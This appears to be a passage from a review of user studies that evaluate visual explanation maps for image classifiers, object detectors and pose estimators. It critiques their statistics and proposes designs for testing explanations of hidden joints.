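Some studies measure how well participants identify an object, which doesn't require them to predict or check the model. In the experiment by Dawoud and colleagues, participants saw an almost black picture and tried to name what it showed. Every four seconds, more of the image appeared, starting with the region that the explanation ranked highest. Participants typed an answer from a list of 17 classes and could try again if they were wrong. Seventy-six people registered, and together they completed 3,836 rounds with 102 images.

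The explanations came from LRP, Occlusion and a simplified ProtoPNet, and the human reference came from the ClickMe game.

| Source of the regions | Rounds in which people named the object | Average number of pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe players | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet had the highest success rate, but it also revealed much more of each picture. LRP and ClickMe did about equally well, although their maps were only weakly correlated. People can therefore recognise an object from quite different parts of it.

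Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods offer people a nearly equal depth of understanding, but the experiment measured only whether the revealed regions contained enough of the object for a person to name it. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful explanation would reveal snow first, and participants would struggle to name the animal. An unfaithful explanation that revealed the wolf's face would score much better. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that showing only the top 10% to 15% of an image can hide evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

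The experiment also lacked a control explanation. Starting every picture in the middle, where the subject usually is, might have worked well too.

In a guessing test, participants see the whole picture with a map over it and say which class the map explains. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, used this test with 200 people to evaluate a correction for maps of vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a word. A common fault of these maps is that they highlight objects even when the word matches nothing in the picture. For example, the map for "sheep" may highlight the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog.

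Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the way the models represent words. Each word is a list of numbers, or vector, and the vectors of related words point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "sheep" and "dog", both of length 1, then

$$a_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; a_{\text{dog}} + a_{\text{rest}}$$

where $a_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Many explanation methods treat the word vector in an approximately linear way, so the map for "sheep" contains a copy of the map for "dog", multiplied by $\cos\theta$. Among the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, the median value of $\cos\theta$ for a pair was 0.61, so the copy can be strong. The correction removes the parts that a word shares with a list of related words and computes the map from the rest.

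The test used 1,500 maps from five methods, with and without the correction. Each photograph contained at least two kinds of object, so participants could not succeed just by naming the only object. They also rated their confidence and then, after learning the correct class, their trust in the explanation. Accuracy, confidence and trust were higher with the correction.

This test measures whether a map distinguishes one class from another, a valuable property that FEM and EigenCAM lack because they ignore the class score. But a program that outlined the object named in the question would also do very well without using the model.

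The correction may even hide part of how the model works. The model's score for "sheep" depends on the whole word vector, including the part it shares with "dog", so a dog in the picture can raise that score. The original map shows this influence, which the corrected map removes. People find the corrected map easier to match with a word, but the original is more useful for understanding why the model gave "sheep" a high score.

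### How much evidence the answers contain

Studies of this kind often report hundreds or thousands of answers from a few dozen people. Those answers are not independent, because some people are consistently better at the task than others. If $n$ people each judge $m$ images, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the answers contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

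$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When 30 people judge 20 images each, they give 600 answers. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those 600 answers are equivalent to 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 207, independent ones. If people are right 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points, rather than the 3.9 that 600 independent answers would give.

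Adding people helps more than adding images. Sixty people who judge ten images each also give 600 answers, but these are worth about 316 independent answers. The original 30 people's answers could not be worth more than 300, which is 30 divided by 0.1, however many images they judged.

Alqaraawi's first online study treated the 192 answers in each group as independent, although they came from only 16 people. This makes differences look more certain than they are. The comparison for maps was still not significant, so the error did not create a false benefit for them. The 2020 study avoided the problem by comparing one average per person.

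The study was still small for the effect it found. The standard deviation of people's averages was about 11 percentage points, twice the 5.6-point difference between the groups. If the true difference is 5.6 points, a repeat with 64 people would find a significant result only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 120 people. Chance, rather than the better choice of examples, could therefore explain why Alqaraawi's first study found no significant effect and the next one did.

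Adding participants does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. Everyone in the 2020 study judged the same 14 images, so even 1,000 participants would only have shown more precisely how maps help with those 14. Kares and colleagues accounted for differences between people when they related automatic scores to performance, but not for differences between their 12 classes. A study can give different participants different images from a large pool and account for variation between both participants and images in the analysis.

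## Testing explanations of pose estimates with people

No published study appears to have shown people a pose estimator's explanation maps and compared the results with those for a control explanation. Semov also describes quality measures as rare in this field and user studies as limited. The closest evidence comes from experiments on what pose models depend on, and from studies in which people judged poses or explanations of software that uses poses.

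People can judge poses. In *A Diagnostic Study of World-Space Human Recovery Under High Camera Dynamics* (2026), 34 participants compared body poses that different methods had recovered from video, with the poses drawn over the video and also shown from the front and from above. They preferred the study's own method about 97% of the time. But it is much harder to recognise a good explanation of how a model arrived at a pose.

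### How the task changes

Explaining a classifier's answer takes one map, while explaining the output of a model that locates 17 keypoints takes 17 maps for every person in the picture, too many for anyone to absorb at once. Merging them would mix the evidence for a wrist with that for an ankle, so participants have to judge one joint at a time.

The positions of the joints also depend on each other. Anyone who can see a shoulder and a wrist can work out roughly where the elbow is, so they can often predict the model's answer without any explanation. A test has to measure how much the map adds to what people already know about arms.

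Errors in pose estimates vary in size and direction. A predicted elbow can be two pixels off or fifty, and it can lie too close to the shoulder or on the other arm. An error of ten pixels may be trivial for a person who fills the frame but half the length of a forearm for someone in the background.

Finally, giving a map a high score for highlighting the area around a joint can reward the wrong map, because the evidence for the joint's position may be elsewhere in the image. This way of scoring is tempting because datasets already contain the positions of joints.

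### The hidden elbow

Suppose a table hides a diner's left elbow. The pose estimator still predicts a position for it, and the explanation map highlights 100 pixels around the shoulder and wrist. The overlap between these pixels and a disc of 30 pixels around the true elbow is zero.

Now suppose that people mark the evidence they would use to find the elbow. They mark 80 pixels on the visible parts of the arm, and 60 of these are also in the map. Together, the map and the marks cover 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the overlap (intersection over union) is 60/120, or 0.5. A second map, which highlights 100 pixels of tablecloth in front of the elbow, gets the opposite result:

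| Map | Overlap with a disc around the elbow | Overlap with the evidence people marked |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder and wrist | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tablecloth in front of the elbow | 0.3 | 0 |

A map of the tablecloth scores higher against the disc, even though the tablecloth contains no part of the arm. The evidence people marked is clearly the better human reference here, but a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Some people might also mark the edge of the table, because it limits where the elbow can be. The score measures only plausibility, so a researcher still has to cover the shoulder and wrist to see whether the predicted elbow moves.

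Eye movements could replace marks, but only if people are trying to locate the joint while the camera records them. *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025) found that people's gaze was closely related to their decisions about how natural a walking figure looked. Someone judging whether an arm moves naturally may look at different places from someone trying to locate its elbow.

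### What pose models depend on

Pose models can locate joints that are hidden in the image. *Adversarial PoseNet* (2017) shows a photograph in which a table completely hides both of a person's legs, yet the network still produced mostly clear heatmaps for the pose. Its predictions for the legs must have come from the rest of the image and from what it had learned about bodies.

*PARE* (2021) locates such evidence by adapting the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus. At each position of the square, it records how far each predicted joint is from the true one, which gives one error map per joint. It then pools the errors over a dataset and displays them on a standard three-dimensional body, so a viewer can see which body parts generally matter for locating the elbow, for example. *NIKI* (2023) uses the same kind of map to compare how accurate later models are when body parts are covered.

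In *Tilting at windmills*, Pytel, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) covered individual keypoints with small circles and measured the loss of accuracy in HRNet, a widely used heatmap model. Covering the nose lowered accuracy on the left eye by about 10%, compared with about 5% for covering the left eye itself. A map for the left eye that highlighted the nose could therefore be faithful even though it would look misplaced. However, the nose lies between the eyes, so in a small figure the circle may partly cover both eyes.

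How they covered the keypoint also mattered. Blacking out the nose reduced accuracy across all keypoints by almost 5%, while blurring it reduced accuracy by 1.2%. Blacking out the whole left side of the body made the predictions for the right shoulder, ear and elbow more accurate. Pytel and colleagues don't explain this, but the model may have had fewer chances to confuse left with right. A participant who assumes that hiding part of a person always worsens the prediction would be wrong in such cases.

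The error in locating a joint depends heavily on what hides it. In *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models Under Occlusions*, Lino, Santiago and Marques (2025) tested two keypoint detectors on computer-generated images of about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, for which they knew the true position of every joint. The table gives the average error in pixels.

| State of the joint | CPN | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|
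| Visible | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Hidden by the person's own body | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Hidden by an object or outside the picture | 19.8 | 28.1 |

Lino and colleagues suggest that detectors locate joints more accurately when the body itself hides them because this is common in training photographs. The elbow behind the table belongs in the last row, where the models' errors are largest and an explanation might help most.

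Another experiment used models that convert two-dimensional joint positions into three-dimensional ones, and disturbed the position of one joint at a time. The wrists, feet, nose and head had the largest errors, but they were also among the hardest joints to place when nothing was disturbed. A study with people that used mostly hidden wrists and visible hips therefore could not separate the effect of hiding a joint from the effect of choosing a difficult one.

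### Explaining a classifier that takes poses as input

Much of the work on explaining human movement concerns skeleton-based action recognition, a step that follows pose estimation. A pose estimator first turns a video into a skeleton, which is a list of joint positions for each frame. A second model then classifies the skeleton's movement as, for example, "writing" or "jumping up", and this second model is the one being explained.

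The second model outputs an ordinary class score, so choosing an explanation target is easy. Its explanations attribute this score to joints rather than pixels. An explanation may show that the right wrist mattered for "writing", but it cannot show why the pose estimator put the wrist where it did. If the estimator swapped the left and right wrists, the explanation would be based on the swapped positions as if they were correct. The explanation also cannot show that the estimator relied on the background, because the classifier never receives the photograph.

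Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), in *Choose Your Explanation*, compared Grad-CAM and SHAP on two such classifiers, one for recognising everyday actions and one for detecting signs of cerebral palsy in infants' movements. In one example of the action "pick up", SHAP assigned the most importance to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM emphasised the left limbs. Both methods usually did better than a random ranking when the researchers disturbed the parts of the network connected to the highest-ranked joints. The exception was Grad-CAM, which gave erratic results when applied to a layer of the cerebral palsy model that selects important moments rather than joints.

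The faithfulness of these explanations is hard to test because a skeleton with a missing or displaced joint may be physically impossible. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) therefore moved joints by only 2.5 centimetres at first, within the tracking error of the camera that recorded them. For "writing", the action that the classifier recognised least well, moving random joints changed the output more than moving the joints Grad-CAM ranked highest. But the output hardly changed in either case, so the test is weak evidence of whether the explanations are faithful.

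The study also found that Grad-CAM and an older method, CAM, gave nearly identical results. This agreement does not independently confirm either method, because their formulas differ only by a constant factor when a network averages each feature map just before a final linear layer.

Coaches and athletes are well placed to judge explanations that name joints. *Skill Profiling with Attributable Reasoning (SPAR)* (2026) describes a boxing system that uses data from wearable sensors to classify people as novices or experts. Coaches can replay a punch as a moving skeleton and see how much credit each joint received. For novices, the pelvis and left hip received about three times as much credit as the next group of joints. But the credits varied so much between the people tested that the order of neighbouring joints was uncertain, and a coach might easily put too much trust in a ranked list. Even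 a thorough study with coaches would test an explanation of the skill classifier, not of a pose estimator.

### The Delft cricket study

*Generating Expertise-Specific Explanations in Cricket Pose Estimation* (Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, sounds like the closest study to a human test of pose explanations. Kumar asked 17 self-described beginners, intermediate players and experts to rate feedback on a batter's form.

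All the feedback concerned one frame of a cover drive, a common cricket shot. The pose estimator MediaPipe located the batter's joints, and the software compared the joint angles with ideal ones. Kumar designed three formats for the feedback: simple instructions for beginners, a comparison with the ideal pose for intermediate players, and a dashboard of figures for experts. Each format came in three lengths, making nine versions. Participants answered seven questions about each version, including how useful and trustworthy it was.

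Beginners gave their highest ratings to the beginner format with one point of feedback, and experts gave theirs to the expert format with nine points. Length seems to have mattered more than format to beginners, who found a single point in the intermediate or expert format more useful than five or nine points in the beginner format. Kumar reports significant differences between the groups, mostly between beginners and experts, and concludes that explanations should match people's expertise.

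The groups averaged fewer than six people, which is very small for this conclusion. With seven questions about nine versions, there are 63 possible comparisons between the groups, so about three could be significant by chance. Participants came from Kumar's own network, and nobody saw a control explanation or had to use the feedback.

More importantly, the feedback explains how a batter's pose differs from an ideal one, not why MediaPipe placed a knee in a particular position. The SHAP values in the expert dashboard came from a companion project, *Explaining Cricket Shot Techniques with Explainable AI* (Martinović, 2025), which calculated them for classifiers that identify the type of shot from MediaPipe's joints. A high SHAP value for the knee means that the knee helped the classifier identify the shot. It doesn't show whether MediaPipe located the knee correctly or whether the batter should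 bend it. Martinović judged the explanation methods himself, using criteria such as clarity and relevance to cricket.

Kumar's written templates also appear to contain a mistake. The thesis measures the knee angle between the hip, knee and ankle, so a straight leg is 180° and a deeper bend gives a smaller angle. But when the angle is too small, the template's advice is to bend the knee more, which would make the angle even smaller. Ratings of usefulness and trust might not reveal such an error.

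### Keypoint markers in an animation app

Alqaraawi tested dots drawn on a camera image, which is also how many apps display a pose. The dots marked image features (small, distinctive patches that software can find again in another picture) rather than body joints. The app used them to line up the frames of a stop-motion animation, so that people could hold the camera by hand. It worked well only when the background had plenty of detail.

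Forty people without technical training each made four short animations. For the last two, they chose one of three backgrounds and explained their choice. Ten people saw no feedback, ten saw every feature the app had found, ten saw only the features it had matched to the previous frame, and ten saw the aligned picture beside the live one. The table shows how many of each group's 20 explanations reflected a correct understanding of what the app needed.

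| Feedback | Correct explanations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| All features found | 8 |
| Matched features only | 14 |
| Aligned picture | 16 |

Some people who saw all the features thought that the dots showed what the app had identified as the moving character. Two of them therefore chose a plain background, which was the worst option. They kept believing this even when dots appeared on a cloud instead of the character. The dots came from an early stage of processing, but participants tended to interpret them as the app's final result.

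The difference between the four groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the test treated each person's two explanations as independent. If each person's two explanations always agreed, the p-value would be about 0.24. Alqaraawi also added the last two groups after comparing the first two. The results are therefore better evidence of how people misread dots than of how much each kind of feedback helps.

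The same misunderstanding could easily arise with poses. A participant who sees a dot on an elbow and a coloured area on a shoulder may think the model has put the elbow in the wrong place. A study should label the dot as the model's prediction and the colour as its evidence, and check that participants know the difference before they start.

### Choosing joints and collecting references

A proper test of pose maps could begin with six joints: the shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle. For each, the researcher would select photographs in which the joint is visible, hidden by the person's own body or hidden by an object. Each of these groups should include predictions that are accurate, slightly off and on the wrong joint. Four photographs for each of the 54 combinations would make 216, which eight participants could cover by judging 27 each.

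Dividing every error by the length of the person's trunk makes errors comparable between people who appear large and small in the image. The true positions of hidden joints should come from a second camera or from computer-generated images like those Lino and colleagues used, because annotators have to guess where hidden joints are in an ordinary photograph.

People who supply the human reference should see neither the model's prediction nor its map. They would do two things:

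1. Click on the place where they think the joint is, even if something hides it. The spread of the clicks shows how precisely people can locate it.
2. Mark everything in the picture that they would use to find it.

When people mark the parts of a photograph they used to locate a joint, they may be wrong about what they used. Researchers can check by showing other participants copies of the photograph with one region covered and asking them to click on the joint. The model can be given the same copies. If covering the wrist moves the average click by 15 pixels and the model's prediction by 3, people depend on the wrist more than the model does. To summarise results from many photographs, researchers could map them onto a standard body, as *PARE* did with its errors.

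### Predicting how a joint will move

In the main test, participants would predict which way the model's estimate of a joint will move if a region is covered. They first study examples that show the model's prediction, its explanation map and the effect of covering various regions. They then see a new photograph without a map, with a dot at the predicted elbow and an outline around, say, the wrist. They drag the dot to where they expect the model to place the elbow once the wrist is covered.

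There is a precedent in classification. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) asked people to predict a classifier's score when only certain patches of an image were visible. For poses, the answer is a movement, so the score should take account of its size and direction. If $m_i$ is the model's actual movement in trial $i$ and $p_i$ is the movement that the participant predicted, then

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert p_i - m_i\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert m_i\rVert}$$

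A participant who predicts every movement perfectly scores 1, and one who always expects the joint to stay still scores 0. Suppose the elbow moves 12 pixels to the right and 5 down, a distance of 13. A participant who predicts 8 pixels to the right is wrong by 6.4 pixels, so the skill for this trial is 1 − 6.4/13, or 0.51. The predicted direction is wrong by about 23 degrees. Direction should count only when the joint moves a meaningful distance, such as 5% of the trunk's length, because the direction of a tiny movement is mostly noise.

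An ordinary explanation map shows how much a region matters but not in which direction it shifts the estimated joint. Participants may learn to predict the size of a movement from the maps while guessing its direction from anatomy. A map with signed credits could help with direction if the signs are meaningful. Bin Zaqy and Bent test this automatically with a measure called directional consistency. The photographs should include some where anatomy suggests the wrong answer, such as when the estimated elbow jumps to the other arm. Researchers should cover each region once with blur and once with grey, and use only regions for which both produce a similar movement.

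### Controls for pose maps

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) offers a good example of controls. In its task with photographs of faces, some participants saw random maps and others saw maps from a model trained to rely on a misleading cue. A study of poses needs further comparisons, all with the same colours and number of highlighted pixels.

| What a group sees in the examples | What the comparison tests |
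|---|---|
| No map | Whether maps help at all |
| A map for a different joint of the same person | Whether the map has to be about the right joint |
| Spots drawn on the neighbouring joints, without using the model | Whether the map teaches more than anatomy |
| A map from a model with random weights | Whether the map has to reflect what the model learned |

The spots are the most demanding control. For the hidden elbow, they would fall on the shoulder and wrist, like the map that overlapped well with people's marks. If participants predict the model's movements as well after seeing the spots as after seeing the real maps, they have learned nothing more about this particular model from the real maps.

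Participants could also judge whether a predicted joint is within, say, a tenth of the trunk's length of its true position. This task is most informative for hidden joints, because people can check a visible joint by looking at it. Researchers should report results separately for each type of joint and for visible and hidden joints. They should not count joints in the same photograph as independent evidence, since a misleading shadow or an unusual posture can affect them all.

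## Judging whether results carry over between vision tasks

Human studies of pose explanations are so scarce that researchers may want to borrow conclusions from classification. Whether that is reasonable depends on the conclusion. Someone who says that Grad-CAM "also works" for pose estimation could be making any of three claims:

- Software can compute a Grad-CAM map for an elbow as well as for the class "racket".
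- If Grad-CAM is better than LIME at explaining classes, it is also better at explaining elbows.
- People learn as much about a pose estimator from its maps as they do about a classifier.

Whether a method can be applied to both tasks, whether it ranks the same on both, and whether it helps people with both are separate claims that each need evidence. A map that software can compute may still be poor, and Grad-CAM could be the best method for both tasks but help people only with the classifier. The ranking also depends on the measure, because a method can rank first on plausibility but lower on faithfulness.

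### Computing maps for other outputs

Researchers have shown that explanation maps can be computed for many kinds of output. Pose estimation needed new explanation targets, and other tasks need similar changes. *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM to networks that perform several tasks at once. Between them, these networks label each pixel with a class (semantic segmentation), estimate its distance from the camera, and predict which way the surface there faces.

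Distance and direction are continuous, so Demetriou and colleagues sorted the predictions into groups and computed a map for each group. They used five equal bands for distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight sectors for direction. This grouping makes the output resemble a set of classes but loses detail. For example, walls at distances of 0.21 and 0.39 fall into the same band and share one map.

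The faithfulness tests removed superpixels in order of importance, but had to measure the change in output differently for each task. For segmentation they tracked the raw class score, and for surface direction the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. If removing a region halves a class score, the ratio of the new score to the original falls from 1 to 0.5. A surface direction has to turn by 60° before its cosine similarity falls that far, and a 30° turn only lowers it to 0.87. A higher score for segmentation than for surface direction therefore doesn't mean the segmentation maps are more faithful. The scores are comparable only between networks or methods on the same task.

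*PiPS* shows that prototype-based explanations can also be computed for an existing segmentation network. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, start from the list of numbers $x$ that describes a location just before the network's final layer, which multiplies it by weights $W$. They rotate both with the same matrix $M$, giving $z = xM$ and $W' = WM$. Since $MM^\top$ is the identity matrix, the output stays the same:

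$$zW'^{\top} = xMM^{\top}W^{\top} = xW^{\top}$$

Training adjusts the rotation so that each number in $z$ is active in one small area. The explanation then pairs that area with patches of training images that strongly activate the same number. For a bus, one row of the explanation might pair its windscreen with windscreens from other photographs. The method mainly suits networks with a linear final layer, and it does not change their accuracy. In contrast, two earlier segmentation models with built-in prototypes scored almost six points below the ordinary network they were based on.

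Twenty-six people without a specialist background rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.60 for whether the feature was in the picture, 3.56 for whether the patches in a row shared one idea, and 3.15 for how much they resembled the picture. Adamczyk and colleagues report that all three averages are significantly above the midpoint of 3. However, they seem to have counted every rating as independent, because their reported test statistics range from about 3,400 to 5,900, and the maximum with one value per person would be 351.

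*PiPS* also reports ratings only for its own explanations. In Frackowiak's survey of classifier explanations, ProtoPNet's prototypes beat ACE and RISE, but the *PiPS* ratings can't show whether people would prefer prototypes for segmentation too.

### Teaching Grad-CAM from human attention

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* gives more direct evidence about how explanation methods rank. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers and object detectors to test whether explanation maps improve when they are made to resemble maps of where people look.

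For classification, Liu and colleagues used eye movements recorded while people viewed 144 ImageNet photographs. In one task, people named the object aloud as quickly as possible, and in another they typed an explanation of its label, as if for a young child. For detection, 49 people searched 160 driving photographs for cars, trucks and buses, and 27 people searched another 160. Liu and colleagues turned the fixations into smooth attention maps.

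They also had to change Grad-CAM, which reduces the gradients of each feature map to a single average. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each containing a car and each with a value of 1. The score for the left car depends only on the left cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and highlights both cars equally. FullGrad-CAM, the new version, multiplies gradients and values cell by cell, so it highlights only the left car. For an object $m$ with score $y^m$, the map is

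$$L^m = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching cells. A variant, FullGrad-CAM++, discards negative gradients first.

The version that learns from people, HAG-XAI, adds only eight adjustable numbers. Four of them set how much weight positive and negative values receive, separately for the gradients and the feature maps:

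$$\varphi(t) = a^{+}\max(t,0) + a^{-}\min(t,0)$$

The other four set the width and strength of two blurs, one applied to the gradients and one to the finished map. Training adjusts all eight to match the maps to human attention as closely as possible. For detectors, the method also rescales each object's map so that large vehicles don't outweigh small ones.

For classifiers, the human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps. Training HAG-XAI on the human maps made it more plausible, and its maps had a correlation above 0.7 with human attention during the explanation task. The training usually made HAG-XAI slightly less faithful, although the insertion score rose for one classifier, Xception.

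For detectors, human attention was usually more faithful than the maps from existing methods, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. HAG-XAI improved both plausibility and faithfulness, except on the deletion score for Faster R-CNN. It therefore tends to rank below Grad-CAM on faithfulness for classifiers and above it for detectors.

Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors and people rely on similar features, which existing methods fail to capture. Their own test of HAG-XAI's components points to a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Higher is better in every column:

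| Detector | Additions to the basic map | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | None | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| YOLOv5s | Blurs only | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| YOLOv5s | All | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Faster R-CNN | Blurs only | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Faster R-CNN | All | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Blurring accounts for nearly all of the change in faithfulness. The detectors' raw maps were speckled or covered in a grid pattern, while the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were already smooth, so blurring had less room to improve them. An ordinary blur chosen without human data might have worked about as well.

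Besides the model's output, the two halves of the study differ in their images and in what people did with them. The classifier half used ImageNet photographs, and people named or explained the objects in them. The detector half used busy street scenes, and people searched them for vehicles. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

Even for detectors, plausibility was a poor predictor of faithfulness on individual images. When faithfulness was measured with the insertion score, the correlation was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for YOLOv5s. With the deletion score, it was close to zero for both.

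The settings learned from driving photographs also gave the best faithfulness scores on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO. But plain Grad-CAM beat FullGrad-CAM on COCO in every category reported, with an overall deletion score of 0.74 against 0.52. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that FullGrad-CAM is more faithful than Grad-CAM for detectors.

The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds that HAG-XAI raised users' trust in the explanations for both classifiers and detectors. For classifiers, however, the explanations had become less faithful, so anyone who measured only trust would miss this and conclude that the method's advantage carries over.

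### When the order changes within classification

A ranking can reverse even when the task stays the same. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) describes experiments in Dresden that reused the 60 photographs, gaze recordings and drawings from Müller and colleagues' comparison of human references. The researchers blacked out all but the most relevant 5% of each photograph, as determined by people's gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI. Grad-CAM and XRAI explained the same classifier, a ResNet-152.

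Participants read a label such as "desert", saw one of these fragments and pressed a key to say whether they matched. In the first experiment, a wrong label could come from any other category, so people could reject "lighthouse" for a patch of sand without recognising a desert. In the second, wrong labels came only from the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows the error rates of the 24 people in the second experiment.

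| Source of the fragment | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

People made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on objects, but fewer than half as many on indoor scenes. Averaged over all photographs, the two methods' error rates did not differ significantly (12.0% and 14.4%), so the average does not show that the better method depends on the type of photograph. Grad-CAM had a significant advantage on landscapes only in the first experiment, and XRAI's advantage on objects appeared only in the second experiment, where the labels were harder to tell apart.

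The fragments suggest why. Grad-CAM often missed the top of a lighthouse, as it had in the earlier comparison. XRAI, which scores whole regions, tended to pick chair seats, table legs or a dark computer screen, while Grad-CAM picked the dishes on a dining table.

In a third experiment, 32 people from the first two experiments rated how well each fragment showed its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for indoor scenes, while Grad-CAM scored 6.7 and 7.2. The reversal isn't fully independent evidence, because these people had already worked with the same fragments.

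The researchers also gave the fragments to the classifier. Like people, it did better with XRAI's fragments of objects than with Grad-CAM's, assigning the correct class an average probability of 0.16 compared with 0.05. But it did poorly with the gaze fragments (0.05), perhaps because they consisted of scattered blobs, although people found them easy. It could not recognise any indoor scene from 5% of the picture. When the researchers revealed a quarter or more, the classifier recognised indoor scenes best from XRAI's fragments, which had been the worst for people at 5%.

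These experiments measure whether a fragment is enough to recognise a scene, not whether people understand the classifier, but they do show that a comparison between classification and pose estimation has to use the same photographs. If a researcher tested classification on landscapes and pose estimation on athletes, the pictures alone could cause a reversal. The comparison also has to use the same network, since *FunnyBirds* found a different best method on each network.

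### How little a rank correlation can show

Researchers often summarise whether an order carries over with a rank correlation, which is easy to overrate when there are only a few methods. The Dresden error rates are an example. For objects, gaze, drawing, XRAI and Grad-CAM rank 1, 2, 3, 4. For landscapes, they rank 2, 1, 4, 3. Every rank differs by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with $n = 4$ sources the correlation is

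$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{4\times 15} = 0.6$$

A correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement when only four methods are ranked. Four items have 24 possible orders, and five of them give a correlation of at least 0.6: the identical order, the three that swap one neighbouring pair, and the one observed here. A random order would therefore do as well 21% of the time, and would match perfectly one time in 24. With nine methods, a correlation of at least 0.6 would occur by chance only about one time in 20.

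The correlation here is positive because the human fragments beat the computed ones in both columns. But a developer needs to know how the two explanation methods rank, and their order is reversed between the columns.

Video results are also hard to compare with results for still images. In *Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025), AI experts rated how reasonable they found maps from six explanation methods, applied to three networks that recognise activities in video. The videos came from two collections, one of varied YouTube clips and one filmed by fixed cameras in homes. The experts preferred a video version of RISE and rated univariate predictors, which assess each region separately, lowest.

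The experts' preference was consistent, which helps anyone choosing among these six methods for video. But they did not rate the same methods on still images, so the study can't show whether their ranking carried over. The networks were also still classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about models with a different kind of output.

### Whether people benefit equally

For object detectors, explanation maps may not help people at all. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 68 people on unusual driving scenes. Participants predicted which vehicles YOLOv5s would find, what it would mistake for a vehicle, and whether its output would change if noise covered part of a vehicle. They then studied examples with the detector's hits, misses and false alarms marked in different colours, and repeated the tests on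 new images. One group also saw FullGrad-CAM++ maps while studying the examples.

Both groups became better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but not at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. The maps made no significant difference to either improvement.

Qi and colleagues propose that people learned nothing new from the explanation maps because they already look at the features the detector uses. In support, they found that maps of where participants looked were about as faithful to the detector as the explanation maps. The same could happen with pose estimation, where people already know that a wrist helps to locate an elbow.

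The quality of the maps is another possible reason, and better maps might have helped. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the same detector, FullGrad-CAM++ had an insertion score of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for HAG-XAI.

Qi and colleagues contrast their result with Alqaraawi's 2020 study of classification, but the benefit of maps in that study was barely significant. A significant result in one study and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the effects differ, especially when the studies used different people, images and questions. Only a study that includes both tasks can test the difference directly.

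How people use the maps may matter more than what the model predicts. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of maps for image classification and related tasks. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. The percentages total more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes.

| What people had to do | Did maps help? |
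|---|---|
| Find a bias in the model | Usually, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn how the model tells similar classes apart | Yes, in two studies |
| Learn to recognise unfamiliar categories, with maps as feedback | Yes, in two studies |
| Understand why the model confuses classes | No |
| Classify images, whether easy or hard | Rarely, and mostly in comparison with guessing |

Müller's explanation for the pattern is that a map shows where the relevant evidence is, but not how the model interprets it. That would explain why maps helped people with the wolf images in Colin and colleagues' study but not with the fox images.

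Maps helped people judge the model mostly when the model was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when it was right. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference, except when people saw only the fragments that a method had selected, as in Dresden.

Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only about half reported any statistical analysis. The percentages also don't reflect the size of the effects. Even so, the review suggests that maps are most likely to help with poses by revealing biases, such as the black borders that gave away the position of knuckles, which He and colleagues found with maps. Maps seem less likely to help a coach decide where a hidden elbow is.

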